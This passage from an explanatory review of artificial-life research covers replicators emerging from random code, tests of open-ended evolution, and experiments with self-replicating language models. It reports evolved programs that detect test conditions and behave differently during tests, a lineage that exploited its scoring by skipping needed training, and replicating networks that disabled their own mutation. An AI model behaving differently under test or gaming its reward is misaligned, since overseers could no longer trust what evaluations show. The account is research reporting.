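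The critique leaves intact the original findings that replicators arise in BFF without a score or a handwritten ancestor, and that they can arise without random mutation. It overturns the claim that interaction is the main reason they appear. Replicators still need interaction to take over, because they spread by overwriting other programs.

### Replicators that also solve tasks

Programs in the BFF soup had no task beyond surviving and copying themselves. Cicala and colleagues built a soup from random Z80 code and also gave its programs mathematical tasks.

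The soup had 524,288 programs of 32 bytes, divided equally among 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial, such as *n*² + *n*, and tested programs on three random inputs. A program that failed had a 30 percent chance of interacting with its partner. A program that passed had a 100 percent chance, minus a penalty for running time. At the usual setting, this left a 70 percent chance for a program that used all 512 permitted steps and a 97 percent chance for one that stopped after 51. Passing the test gave a program more opportunities to run its own copying code, but the test itself did not copy the program.

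The first replicators repeated a pair of instructions that loaded bytes and pushed them into the partner's memory. They needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Replicators based on LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory, later replaced them. LDIR replicators needed only a few bytes for copying and could use the rest to compute. They also survived mutations better, and they took over even when there were no tasks to solve, though more slowly.

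Cicala and colleagues then disabled LDIR and two related instructions. A longer loop, based on an instruction that copies one byte at a time, replaced LDIR consistently only in runs with tasks. Without tasks, this change was still incomplete after ten million epochs. A lack of interactions can't explain the slower change, because the control without tasks let every program interact at every opportunity. Explicit selection for computing therefore affected how programs copied themselves, even though it did not reward copying.

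Because running time was penalized, many programs also evolved to halt as soon as they had the answer. A minority halted only during the test. The software stored the task's input in one of the processor's registers, which was nonzero in 15 of 16 tests but always zero during an interaction, and these programs used that register's value to determine whether to halt. As in Ofria's test, the programs responded to an incidental difference between test and normal conditions, but here the response saved running time and did not hide anything.

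Without links between the niches, programs solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials such as 2*n*. When 5 percent of pairings drew a partner from the whole soup, solutions to easy tasks spread to other niches and served as starting points for harder ones, as simpler functions did in the EQU experiment. When half of all pairings did so, programs solved fewer tasks. Giving an isolated task the entire population of 524,288 programs did not help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly correct answers.

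The researchers also ran a version in which the software did the copying. Programs in this version solved more of the hard tasks, probably because they could use all 32 bytes for computing and always inherited their code intact. When programs had to copy themselves, solutions to the same task came from a wider variety of earlier niches, but this variety did not improve performance. Building replication into the software seems better if the goal is only to solve problems.

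### What the instruction set contributes

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried several other languages, and the results varied widely. One was a variant of Forth, a language that keeps its working values on a stack. In this variant, a single byte can copy itself into the partner program. This one-byte replicator soon developed into replicators that copied whole programs, and nearly every soup went from random code to replicators within 1,000 epochs.

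SUBLEQ, at the other extreme, has a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They designed a variant, RSUBLEQ4, in which a replicator needs only 25 bytes. No replicator arose from random code in either language. When they added a handwritten one, its descendants often took over the soup, so the languages can sustain replication.

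| Language | Shortest replicator reported | Result from random code |
|---|---|---|
| Forth variant | 1 byte | Takeover in nearly every soup within 1,000 epochs |
| Original Amoeba | 5 operations | 1 random program in 10,000 replicates |
| Avida | 8 instructions | 1 genome of that length in 228 million replicates |
| RSUBLEQ4 | 25 bytes | None after billions of executions |

These systems differ in many ways besides length, so the table can't show how much length alone matters. The pattern does fit the arithmetic, since the chance that 25 random bytes form a particular sequence is 1 in 256^25, or about 1 in 10^60. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think length is critical but probably not the only factor. For instance, the Forth instructions that worked so well with paired programs produced no replicators in a single long memory, even after the researchers adapted them. A handwritten replicator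 did survive there and spread through the whole memory.

SUBLEQ is also computationally universal, meaning it can express any computation given enough time and memory. Universality therefore does not make replicators likely to arise. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) proves that it doesn't always make them possible either. The paper studies cellular automata, in which each cell of a grid repeatedly updates its state based on its own state and its neighbours' states.

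The counterexample from Cotler and colleagues contains moving heads that read and write symbols, like the head of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A single head can carry out any computation. But each head marks the cells it visits, and a head halts when it comes close to another head or reaches a cell that another head has marked. No head can build or recruit another, so no active pattern can multiply without limit. Cotler and colleagues also define a stronger kind of universality, in which an automaton can reproduce the behaviour of every other automaton of the same dimension, cell by cell. This guarantees that replicators are possible, but not that they will arise.

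The result is consistent with the existence of quines, programs that print their own source code, which can be written in any universal language. A quine copies only a description, and something else has to turn that description into a working machine. Cotler and colleagues point out that in systems such as Tierra and BFF, the virtual machine does this by running any code that a program copies. Von Neumann's replicator had to build its own machinery as well as copy its description, and estimates of its size range from 50,000 to 200,000 cells.

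Replication can arise easily from random code when a short sequence is enough to copy a program and the computer supplies everything needed to run the copy. The designer chooses both conditions. In the soup built by Cicala and colleagues, for example, the LDIR replicator needs only four bytes because the emulator's starting values already specify where copying begins and how much to copy. These experiments can't give a general probability that replication will arise, because it is nearly certain with some instruction sets and has never been observed with others.

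## Long-run measurement of whether novelty continues

Replicators can adapt quickly and then stop producing anything new. When Ray favoured small programs in Tierra, they shrank to a few dozen instructions and improved no further. Life on Earth, by contrast, seems to have kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Researchers call this open-ended evolution, and building a digital system capable of it is one of the main aims of artificial life.

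Researchers do not agree on what "open-ended evolution" means, and *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports no full consensus. They disagree partly because several different things can continue without end. A population whose unused code keeps mutating can produce new genotypes forever without producing new adaptations. New adaptations need not be more complex, as Tierra's shrinking programs show. And organisms can grow more complex without ever combining into a new kind of individual, such as the animals and plants that formed from single cells.

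In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) distinguish several hallmarks of open-ended evolution that build on one another. Novelty requires change, lasting growth in complexity or diversity requires novelty, and new kinds of individual usually form from parts that are already complex and diverse. Dolson and colleagues think a fully open-ended system needs all of these hallmarks, and that open-endedness is a matter of degree.

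Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, qualifies the comparison with biology by noting that much of modern life is single-celled and has probably changed little in complexity for a few billion years. If complexity has kept rising, the maximum has risen, but not the complexity of every lineage.

### Counting how long innovations last

The most widely discussed test comes from *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* by Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998). They reasoned that a useful innovation tends to persist, so an observer can detect adaptation by recording how long components of the system last. The observer first chooses what to count as components, such as genotypes or biological families, and gives each component *i* a counter.

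- Activity, *aᵢ*, is the number of time steps for which the component has existed. It falls to zero if the component goes extinct.
- Diversity, *D*, is the number of components that exist now.
- Total activity, *A*, is the sum of *aᵢ* over all components.
- Mean activity is *A*/*D*.
- New activity is the sum of *aᵢ* over components with activity between *a*₀ and *a*₁, divided by *D*. The lower limit excludes components that may have survived by luck, and the upper limit excludes old ones.

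Consider three components, with *a*₀ = 4 and *a*₁ = 6.

| | Step 10 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| X, which appeared at step 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Y, which appeared at step 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Z, which appeared at step 9 | 2 | extinct |
| Diversity | 3 | 2 |
| Total activity | 17 | 17 |
| Mean activity | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| New activity | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Mean activity and new activity both rise at step 11, mostly because Z, a young component, died. If Z had survived, they would have risen only to 6.7 and 2.0. A value from a single step is therefore weak evidence, so the test uses long-term trends.

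Components can also last a long time by chance. To measure this, Bedau and colleagues ran a "neutral shadow" beside each simulation. Whenever an organism was born or died in the real run, the software picked a random organism in the shadow to reproduce or die. The shadow had the same mutation rate but no selection. They set *a*₀ and *a*₁ on either side of the activity level at which the distributions from the two runs crossed, and subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's.

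When mutation almost never happens, one genotype stays in the population indefinitely and mean activity rises by one unit per step. It rises just as fast in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's activity gives zero, as it should for a population that isn't evolving.

### What passed and what failed

Bedau and colleagues sorted long-term behaviour into three classes. Alastair Channon later divided the third, in which total activity grows without limit, by whether the growth comes from diversity, mean activity, or both.

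| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | All neutral shadows |
| 2: bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | Echo, at some settings |
| 3a: unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | Fossil record |
| 3b: unbounded activity | bounded | positive | unbounded | Geb |

Echo is a simulation by the computer scientist John Holland in which agents fight, trade and mate, depending on whether strings of letters in their genomes match. Bedau and colleagues varied its mutation rate, how often agents interacted and the tax that agents paid to stay alive, but its diversity never grew without limit. Echo fell into class 1 at very low and very high mutation rates, and into class 2 at moderate rates if interactions were frequent and the tax was fairly high.

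The fossil analysis used two data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Diversity rose over the long term in both, despite mass extinctions, while mean activity stayed bounded.

Bedau and colleagues tested the fossil record less strictly than Echo. Nobody can run a neutral shadow of the fossil record, so they assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. They acknowledge that recent fossils are easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. The contrast with Echo is probably real, but the fossil record's place in class 3 is less secure than it appears in the table.

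*An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* reports that neither Tierra nor Echo showed unbounded activity when Bedau applied his statistics to them. In Tierra, Maley suggests, this was because most innovations after the first parasites drove earlier types extinct without opening up unused resources, so new types replaced old ones and diversity did not expand.

The definition of "unbounded" also causes problems. Bedau and colleagues call a quantity unbounded if its highest value so far, divided by time, stays above zero as time goes to infinity. Growth must therefore be at least roughly linear, so diversity that grew with the square root of time would count as bounded even though it never stopped growing. Nobody can observe infinite time either, and Dolson and colleagues say that researchers seem to have judged boundedness by whether a line on a graph levelled off. They recommend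 fitting several mathematical models to the data and checking whether the best-fitting one has a limit.

### Geb

Channon's system, Geb, is the best-known artificial system to pass the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* describes a grid of 20 by 20 squares that can hold up to 400 agents. Each agent has a neural network that grows according to rules in its genome and receives signals from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn, move, reproduce with the agent in front of it, or kill that agent. Geb has no fitness function, and selection comes only from what agents do to each other.

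The first successful agents always turned in circles while trying to fight and mate at once, and kept one another active with their signals. Other agents then evolved to detect those signals and turn towards their source. Later agents were too complicated for Channon to explain.

Channon counted as components the parts of the genetic rules that agents actually used to build their networks. In a typical run of six million time steps, with more than 580 million births, total and mean activity kept climbing well above the shadow's, and new components kept becoming established. Diversity was bounded, as it had to be in such a small world. These results put Geb in class 3b.

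Channon then found two serious faults in the test. The shadow starts identical to the real population but diverges from it, so after millions of steps it is a poor control. Mean activity is also too easy to raise. In a population that always holds 50 components, a single component that never dies raises the mean by 1/50 of a unit at every step.

To fix the first fault, Channon reset the shadow to match the real population after every 1,000 time steps. A component gained a point if it survived the interval in the real run but not in the shadow, and lost a point if the reverse happened. The score of a component with no adaptive value would wander randomly around zero. No score fell as low as −30 in any run, so Channon treated a score of +30 as evidence of adaptation. To fix the second fault, he also measured the median, which a few immortal components can't raise.

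Geb also passed the revised test, and its median activity kept rising. Of the 20 runs, three effectively died out, and two stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon blames the small population, which seems reasonable, but a quarter of the runs still failed. He concludes cautiously that there is reason to believe Geb's evolution is unbounded.

### Passing the test without interesting novelty

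Maley tried to pass the original test with the simplest models he could. His third, Urmodel 3, has a 256 by 256 grid of "hosts", each with a fixed string of 32 bits. "Parasites" spread from host to host, occasionally mutate, and displace neighbours whose strings match the host no better than their own. Maley stopped the model when parasites had filled half the grid. Diversity and mean activity grew until then, and he classified the result as unbounded evolutionary activity.

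He wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with Urmodel 3 as an open-ended system. Its niches were fixed from outside, and nothing it produced could surprise anyone. He proposed that an open-ended system should also create its own niches, and he wanted a measure of complexity that could grow.

Channon rejects the claim that Urmodel 3 passed, because the model had less new activity than its shadow and Maley only assumed that it would overtake the shadow later. Channon also objects that Maley examined only the period of initial growth. The first objection is decisive for Urmodel 3. The second is weaker, because Maley argues that life on Earth is also still in its growth phase, with most of the available energy unused. It is hard to see why a record of growth should be enough for the fossil record but not for a model.

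Geb is therefore the only system here with a strong claim to have met the activity criterion, but researchers still dispute how much meeting it shows. Channon reports that Stout and Spector tried to pass the revised test with deliberately unlifelike systems and failed, which is good evidence that the test is not trivial. But Dolson and colleagues point out that activity also accumulates when selection preserves existing components unchanged. If more than half of the components persist, even the median activity rises without limit, though the rest of the population may be doing nothing unusual. They think a system can reach the top class relatively easily without being open-ended in any interesting sense, and they describe a consensus that, as of 2019, no system was close to full open-endedness.

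Some researchers have changed how activity accumulates. *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of creatures in a continuous cellular automaton, includes a measure in which a component gains activity only while its share of the population is growing, so a component that merely persists adds nothing.

Geb's statistics indicate that new components keep proving useful, but Channon could not say what the later ones did. He calls this a significant weakness and suggests giving the agents evolving bodies, so that people could see new behaviour in how they move.

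### The MODES measures

The MODES toolbox gives four numbers that researchers can compare across experiments, rather than a single pass or fail. It replaces the shadow run with a simpler filter that counts a component only if it still has descendants a set number of generations later. Some components can still pass this filter by luck. Without selection, a well-mixed asexual population of *N* organisms takes a median of 2*N* generations to descend entirely from one member of the starting population, and sometimes much longer.

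When the components are genomes, the software also replaces each instruction with one that does nothing and keeps only the positions where this lowers fitness, so genomes that differ only in useless code count as the same. It then calculates the following.

- Change is the number of components that pass the filter now but did not at the previous check.
- Novelty is the number that pass now and have never passed before.
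- Complexity is the largest number of meaningful positions in any genome that passes.
- Ecology is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is each component's share of those that pass.

Suppose genomes A and B passed the last check, and B and C pass the current one in equal numbers. Change is 1 and ecology is 1 bit. Novelty is 1 if C has never passed before and 0 if it has. A population that cycles among old solutions therefore has a lot of change but no novelty.

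Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on Avida and on NK landscapes, simple artificial problems in which the fitness of a string of *N* bits depends on how each bit combines with *K* others. With 20 bits, nearly every standard population had stopped producing novelty by the end. A higher mutation rate kept novelty going but lowered complexity. Part of that novelty came from drift, because new genomes arose fast enough for some to last through the filter by chance.

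In Avida, novelty declined more slowly, presumably because beneficial mutations became harder to find. Complexity depended on which tasks the environment rewarded. With no rewarded tasks, it rose quickly, then fell and levelled off as organisms streamlined their copying code, but it was still rising at the end of the runs that rewarded the nine logic functions. Novelty declined in those same populations while complexity rose, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

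*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* objects that some of the four measures make sense only in Avida. This is too strong, since Dolson and colleagues also ran all four on NK landscapes. But the complexity measure does need a genome whose parts can be disabled one at a time, and none of the four detects new kinds of individual.

### Why evolution slows down

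The simplest explanation for why novelty stops is that a population runs out of things to gain. The Avida results support this, because organisms with no tasks soon had little left to improve except copying speed. NK landscapes are an extreme case, because complexity can't exceed the number of bits. A longer list of tasks delays the point at which novelty stops. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) describes a more general version of this tactic, in which researchers define a huge space of possible entities, start in a small part of it, and watch novelty continue until the space runs out.

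Fixed forms of interaction may also limit novelty. Taylor argues that organisms can interact only in ways the language already permits. The logic is convincing, but it doesn't establish how soon the limit takes effect. Geb has only a few built-in actions, yet its activity was still growing after millions of steps. Its agents can use each other's signals in indefinitely many combinations, so a short list of actions does not by itself stop evolution.

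A third explanation is a shortage of niches. Dolson (2019), in *On the Constructive Power of Ecology in Open-Ended Evolving Systems*, argues that ecological interactions create feedback that promotes diversification. The NK experiments give this only partial support. The only treatment that reliably raised the ecology measure reduced the fitness of organisms that resembled others. It also increased change, but not novelty at the end. Populations apparently cycled through genomes they had already found. Penalizing similarity can keep several types alive, but novelty probably continues only if new types create new opportunities.

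Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley built a world called Chromaria to test such conditions. Its inhabitants are coloured circles controlled by neural networks. To reproduce, a circle must find a place that matches its colours and plant itself there. Its body then becomes part of the landscape in which later circles must find a match.

According to Dolson and colleagues, Soros used the Chromaria simulation to test three proposed requirements for open-ended evolution. The requirements are that organisms must meet some minimum standard before they reproduce, that new types must create new ways of meeting that standard, and that organisms must control how they interact with the world. Soros removed these conditions in control experiments and found strong evidence that change and novelty in Chromaria depended on all three.

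This is better evidence than watching one system succeed or fail, because the controls differ from the full world in a known way. But it does not show that the conditions are necessary in other systems. In Chromaria, organisms can reproduce only by finding a matching place, so preventing new types from creating such places was always likely to do great damage. It also does not show that the three conditions together are enough.

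### Larger worlds and longer runs

Some systems may appear to stagnate, or to keep producing novelty, only because their runs were too short. *Seeking Open-Ended Evolution in Swarm Chemistry II* (2018) reports runs of 300,000 time steps in a system of moving, interacting particles, ten times as long as in earlier studies. The longer runs suggested that the dynamics seen in the earlier studies might have been only the system settling down from its starting state.

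Dolson and colleagues compared Avida populations of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 organisms. Larger populations changed slightly more when the nine functions earned rewards, but size had little effect on change when no tasks were rewarded.

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, October 2025) reported a much larger test, in simulated worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 cells with more than 60,000 agents at a time. Each agent had its own small neural network and received no reward. It had to collect water, energy and biomass to survive, and if it had enough of them, it could make a mutated copy of itself.

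One world had a beach beside the sea. Agents that wandered ashore often failed to find their way back, and left their biomass on land when they died. In a representative run where agents had no compass sense, so much biomass ended up on land that the population in the water starved, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. With a compass, after about 150,000 steps some agents began to travel inland, feed and return to the water, and by step 200,000 they had cleared the beach of biomass.

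Bejjani and colleagues repeated this in five world sizes, with starting populations from 128 to 32,768 and four runs of each kind. Agents with a compass evolved the inland trips in every run in worlds of 256 by 256 cells or larger, but less reliably in smaller ones. Further runs at two of the sizes confirmed that extinction was rarer and took longer in the larger world.

In a separate experiment, agents lived in an ocean world where they could attack one another. Agents that could see moved less and ate more than blind agents, and about three-quarters of their attacks killed the target. Their populations were also larger and steadier. Results varied less between runs in the larger worlds.

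These experiments support the view that small worlds can prevent a behaviour from evolving, or kill the population before the behaviour evolves. They do not test whether novelty continues. Bejjani and colleagues measured particular behaviours and did not apply activity statistics or MODES. In their example with a compass, the population stayed largely stable after the beach was cleared until the run ended at two million steps. A bigger world may have allowed one more innovation without removing whatever limits the number of innovations.

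### New levels of organization

The limit set by how a system represents its organisms is the hardest to test. If every individual is a single genome in a single cell, a group of organisms can cooperate but can never become one individual with its own offspring. Goldsby and colleagues avoided this limit by building group reproduction into their world of multicells, and researchers use DISHTINY to study how groups become individuals.

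Measurement has the same problem as design. Bedau and colleagues admit that someone must choose the components before collecting any statistics, so new kinds of component go uncounted. They reply that a major innovation should leave traces at lower levels. For example, counting cell types would reveal a burst of activity when multicellular life appeared. This is reasonable for animals, but it only works if the innovation affects the chosen level. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) is more pessimistic, holding that an open-ended system eventually moves outside any measure based on the current model of its behaviour.

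### Definitions that depend on an observer

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if it is both novel and learnable to an observer who watches its products in order and tries to predict later ones. The system is novel if an observer who stops learning at some point finds later products increasingly hard to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the history makes a given later product easier to predict.

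Random static does not count as open-ended under this definition, because watching more of it does not help anyone predict the next image. A system that repeats itself doesn't count either, since it soon stops being surprising. The Go program AlphaGo can count as open-ended for human players, who found its strategies surprising and could learn from them. But AlphaGo only plays Go, so it would not satisfy anyone who expects new kinds of individual or niche. The definition avoids choosing components in advance, but it makes open-endedness depend on who is watching and for how long.

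*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ASAL, a method that passes images from a simulation to a model trained on pictures and text, which turns each image into a list of numbers. One version of the search looks for simulation rules that keep producing images in new regions of that numerical space. Among cellular automata, it found rules that were open-ended by this measure, as Conway's Game of Life is. A successor, ASAL++ (2025), uses a second model to propose the next target for the search based on what a simulation has produced so far.

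These methods find interesting worlds far faster than a person could by hand. The score measures how much the images differ in one model's representation, so it can miss a new strategy that leaves the picture unchanged or rise with a visual change that has no adaptive value. ASAL also explicitly selects the rules of the worlds. Many of those worlds, including the Game of Life, contain no built-in population that inherits, varies and competes, so a high score there is not evidence that natural selection keeps producing new adaptations.

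## Experiments in which language models replicate

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested whether such models can evolve as digital organisms do. The study is the most direct test of artificial life results on language models, but it has a single author and the manuscript is still awaiting acceptance. An AI coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, helped write the code, run the experiments and analyse the data, and Hintze reviewed its work.

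### Four ways for a model to reproduce

Hintze compares several modes of reproduction, which differ in what the offspring inherits.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | The parent's weights | None | No separate experiment |
| Text genome | A program that trains a new network | Errors when the parent writes out the program | About a million weights |
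| Mutated weights | The parent's weights with random changes | The random changes | About 10,000 weights |
| Teaching | A text genome, and whatever the child learns from its parent's output | Errors in the genome and incomplete learning | 600 million weights |

No experiment is needed to show that selection cannot act among exact copies of a single model, because they do not meet Lewontin's requirement that individuals differ. If several different models copied themselves exactly, selection could still favour the one that copied fastest, but it could only reduce the existing variety. Once one model had displaced the others, evolution would stop until something other than copying supplied new variants.

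### Selection for accurate copying

In the text-genome mode, the genome is a program that trains a new network to write out that same program. The experimenter's software runs the program, prompts the trained network and treats its output as the offspring's genome. A poorly trained network makes errors in the output, which serve as mutations.

Hintze asked existing language models to write such genomes, so the resulting replicators all had a designer, unlike those in the BFF soup. Seven models succeeded, meaning their replicators had viable grandchildren. Five were frontier models, and the other two had about 30 billion weights each. Models with up to 8 billion weights failed in ten conversations each.

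Hintze's first replicator copied itself too accurately for selection to improve it much, so he deliberately built a poor one with about 27,000 weights. He also made several of its training settings depend on many separate lines of the genome, so that a mutation could change a setting slightly without breaking the program.

A population of 100 organisms then evolved, each with a fixed allowance of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. An organism used some of these to train itself and one trillion to produce each offspring. The ancestor's training used 15.6 trillion, which left enough for 24 offspring. The software pooled all the offspring and drew the next 100 organisms from them at random. It did not score the organisms, so an organism could succeed only by leaving more offspring or more viable ones.

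The ancestor copied itself exactly in about 5.5 percent of its offspring. After 16 generations, the average for viable organisms was 92 percent. Two mutations account for the change:

- The first appeared in generation 2 and made the network slightly wider. This raised the cost of training, so the organism left 21 offspring instead of 24, but 12 of them were exact copies, compared with 2 for the ancestor.
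- The second appeared in generation 3 and made the network learn faster. The organism left 25 offspring, of which 21 were exact copies.

All 88 viable organisms in the last generation had inherited both mutations. As in the experiments on mutation rates, an organism could gain by leaving fewer offspring if more of them were viable.

The experiment used a single population, with only 7 to 12 viable organisms in each of generations 1 to 3, so chance probably had a large influence on which lineage survived. Chance alone is unlikely to explain so large an improvement in copying. However, selection corrected a fault that Hintze had introduced and made easy to correct.

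In an earlier version, the software chose parents in proportion to how little computation they used for training and did not count their viable offspring. In generation 17, it chose a mutant that barely trained its network in 99 of the 100 parent draws. None of the mutant's offspring could replicate, and the population died out in generation 18. The exploit resembles the GenProg programs that slept forever to save processor time, although those programs did not have to copy themselves. Here the score rewarded organisms for skipping the training they needed to replicate. Avida prevents a similar failure by giving rewards only when an organism divides.

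### Selected and unselected parts of a genome

Populations were too expensive to follow for hundreds of generations, so Hintze also followed three single lineages. At each step, the software tested some of the current organism's children and continued with a good one, even if it was worse than its parent. Selection was therefore explicit, and the software also had safeguards against a lineage dying out by accident.

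One genome included a controller for a simple task in which an agent has to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has a blind spot, so it cannot tell the two apart from a single look and has to remember what it saw. The controller is a string of 64 letters, each with 12 possible values, so there are about 10^69 possible controllers. Random controllers get about 47 percent of the 80 test trials right, and the best controller without memory gets 77.5 percent right.

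The lineage's score passed the limit for controllers without memory within 8 steps. It reached a perfect score at step 107, after 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. When Hintze disabled the perfect controller's memory, its score fell to 50 percent, so the lineage had evolved to use memory.

This worked because the genome trained its network to make uncertain predictions about the controller and confident ones about everything else. Offspring differed from their parent in about 4 of the controller's 64 letters, and on average 16 out of 20 were otherwise identical to it. The language model did not make the search faster. When Hintze applied the same procedure to the controller alone in 30 simulated lineages, with an ordinary program making the mutations, the lineages improved at about the same rate.

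Parts of the genome that did not affect the score changed too. At step 2, a mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy, which did not count against the organism in this lineage. At step 97, another mutation left the mutation code unable to write 3 of the 12 letters. In a longer run, the lineage might therefore have lost more of its ability to adapt.

The second genome carried 100 facts as questions and answers, and its network could answer all of the questions at the start. Selection acted only on how accurately and efficiently the genome was copied. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the facts, one of which had become a question about whether "Sporo" was played at Wimbledon. The lineage then answered 84 of the questions correctly.

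The third genome carried a short story that the program copied but never used. Over 300 steps the story lost its title and 40 percent of its length, and its meaning moved steadily away from the original. Hintze describes this as drift, but selection probably favoured the deletions, because shorter genomes were cheaper to copy and cost was part of fitness in this lineage.

The same lineage reduced the resources needed to make a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each piece of text to earlier ones. Though hardly a language model any more, the network could still reproduce its genome by storing which character belonged at each position.

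### Weights as the genome

Copying the weights to each offspring avoids the computation needed to train it from scratch. Hintze built a replicator with 10,761 weights that changed some of them at random whenever it made a copy, to allow evolution. The network also wrote the program that did the copying and a controller for the block-catching task. A child inherited the weights but not the written program, so errors in the program mattered only if they came from the weights.

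An organism's fitness was zero if its program did not work and otherwise 1.2^*c*, where *c* was the number of the 80 trials its controller handled correctly. The ancestor handled 40, so an organism with a perfect controller would have been about 1,500 times (1.2^40) as fit. Hintze evolved 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations.

At every rate, accuracy rose from 50 percent to an average of only 57 to 60 percent and then stalled. It stalled because most mutations that had any visible effect damaged the replicator instead of varying the controller. A change to one weight could alter any part of the written program, and about 70 percent of that program was code for reproduction. Weak selection can't explain the stall, since each additional correct trial raised fitness by 20 percent.

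Viability also fell over time, and fell faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, which changed about one weight per copy, most populations died out. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate faster than selection removes them. The long Tierra runs that ended with sterile offspring may have failed in a similar way.

Twelve other populations at the highest mutation rate survived because they stopped mutating. In each, the weights had changed so that the network turned the instruction for mutating its weights into a comment, which the computer ignores. For 20 generations, every child's weights were identical to its parent's. The change arose independently in all 12 populations.

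### Why a non-mutator wins

A non-mutator spreads because none of its children carries a new fatal mutation. If 10 percent of an ordinary organism's children do, the descendants of a non-mutator with an equally good controller multiply by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation relative to the others. If the non-mutator starts as one organism in 100 and its line is not lost by chance, its descendants outnumber the others about two to one after 50 generations.

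The others could have kept up by improving their controllers, since one more correct trial is worth 20 percent, but improvements had become too rare. At the lowest mutation rate, only about 3 percent of copies had any changed weights, so a non-mutator could gain at most about 3 percent. This may be why populations froze only at the highest rate.

The change is also hard to undo. A lineage with a low mutation rate still occasionally produces a mutant with a higher rate, but once the rate is exactly zero, no mutants arise that could raise it again.

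Hintze tried to prevent freezing by assigning zero fitness to every child identical to its parent. All 80 populations in this test died out, either from meltdown or because too few children differed from their parents. At the lowest mutation rate, the rule alone would have eliminated about 97 percent of children at the start, so those runs provide little evidence about what prevents freezing.

An earlier experiment had a different outcome. Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, evolved 1,000 small networks for 6,000 generations. Each network learned to copy 100-bit strings and to recognise handwritten digits. Its own string determined its design and training settings, and errors in copying that string were the mutations. The average mutation rate fell 175-fold, to about 0.04 per copy, but did not reach zero.

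One mutant from that experiment shows how strong the pressure for accurate copying can be. Its accuracy on the digits rose from 93 to 96 percent, but its mutation rate rose from less than 0.02 to 5.5 mutations per copy. Only about 6 percent of its offspring were viable, compared with more than 99 percent for its parent. Because Shvartzman and Ram define fitness as accuracy multiplied by offspring survival, the mutant's fitness was about one-fifteenth of its parent's.

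These networks had to learn to copy, so their copying could become more accurate only gradually. In Hintze's replicator, a computer command copied the weights perfectly and a separate instruction added mutations, so disabling that instruction was enough to stop mutation. This difference probably explains why only Hintze's populations stopped evolving. In Avida, selection also lowered mutation rates too far for long-term adaptation.

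Hintze concludes that evolution in models that copy their own weights may limit itself. The argument is convincing where the replicator controls its own mutations and most of them are harmful, but it doesn't apply where people or outside software keep changing the models. He also tested only tiny networks and a narrow range of settings, and a larger network might tolerate random weight changes better.

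### Teaching a child from its parent's output

Hintze tested reproduction in a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million weights. Its developers trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, or short pieces of text. No genome of practical length could contain that much text, so the child has to learn from what its parent writes. The parent was too small to write a replicator unaided, so Hintze first had to train it to produce one.

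The child started with random weights and learned to match its parent's predictions on text the parent had generated. Hintze then tested the child on seven benchmarks and measured how much of the parent's margin over chance it recovered. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent and the parent scores 70 percent, a child that scores 40 percent recovers a third of the margin.

A child trained on 2 billion tokens recovered about a third of its parent's knowledge. Generating the text and training the child took about two days on a rented data-centre processor, at a cost of $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. The genome was copied much more reliably than the knowledge. Once a child had trained on about 1 billion tokens, most of the offspring genomes it produced worked, and many were exact copies.

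The child was trained on only about one eighteen-thousandth as much text as its parent, so low recovery is not surprising. It is uncertain whether more training would close the gap, because the best-fitting curve levels off at about 41 percent of the margin, but a straight line fits about equally well. The evidence of a limit is stronger for how closely the child's predictions match its parent's, because the remaining difference approaches a floor above zero. The child also better retained the facts that its parent predicted with the most confidence.

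Hintze expects each further generation to lose more, as other studies have found when models train on the output of earlier models, but he did not measure this. Although a child trained on 800 million tokens produced a grandchild, he reports benchmark results for only one generation.

He estimates that training a child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and that training a population of 100 on one consumer graphics card would take about four and a half years. A hobbyist could not afford to evolve such a population, but a large company could, since one generation would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 at the rental prices he gives. The loss of knowledge seems a more lasting obstacle than the price.

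### Copying combined with fine-tuning

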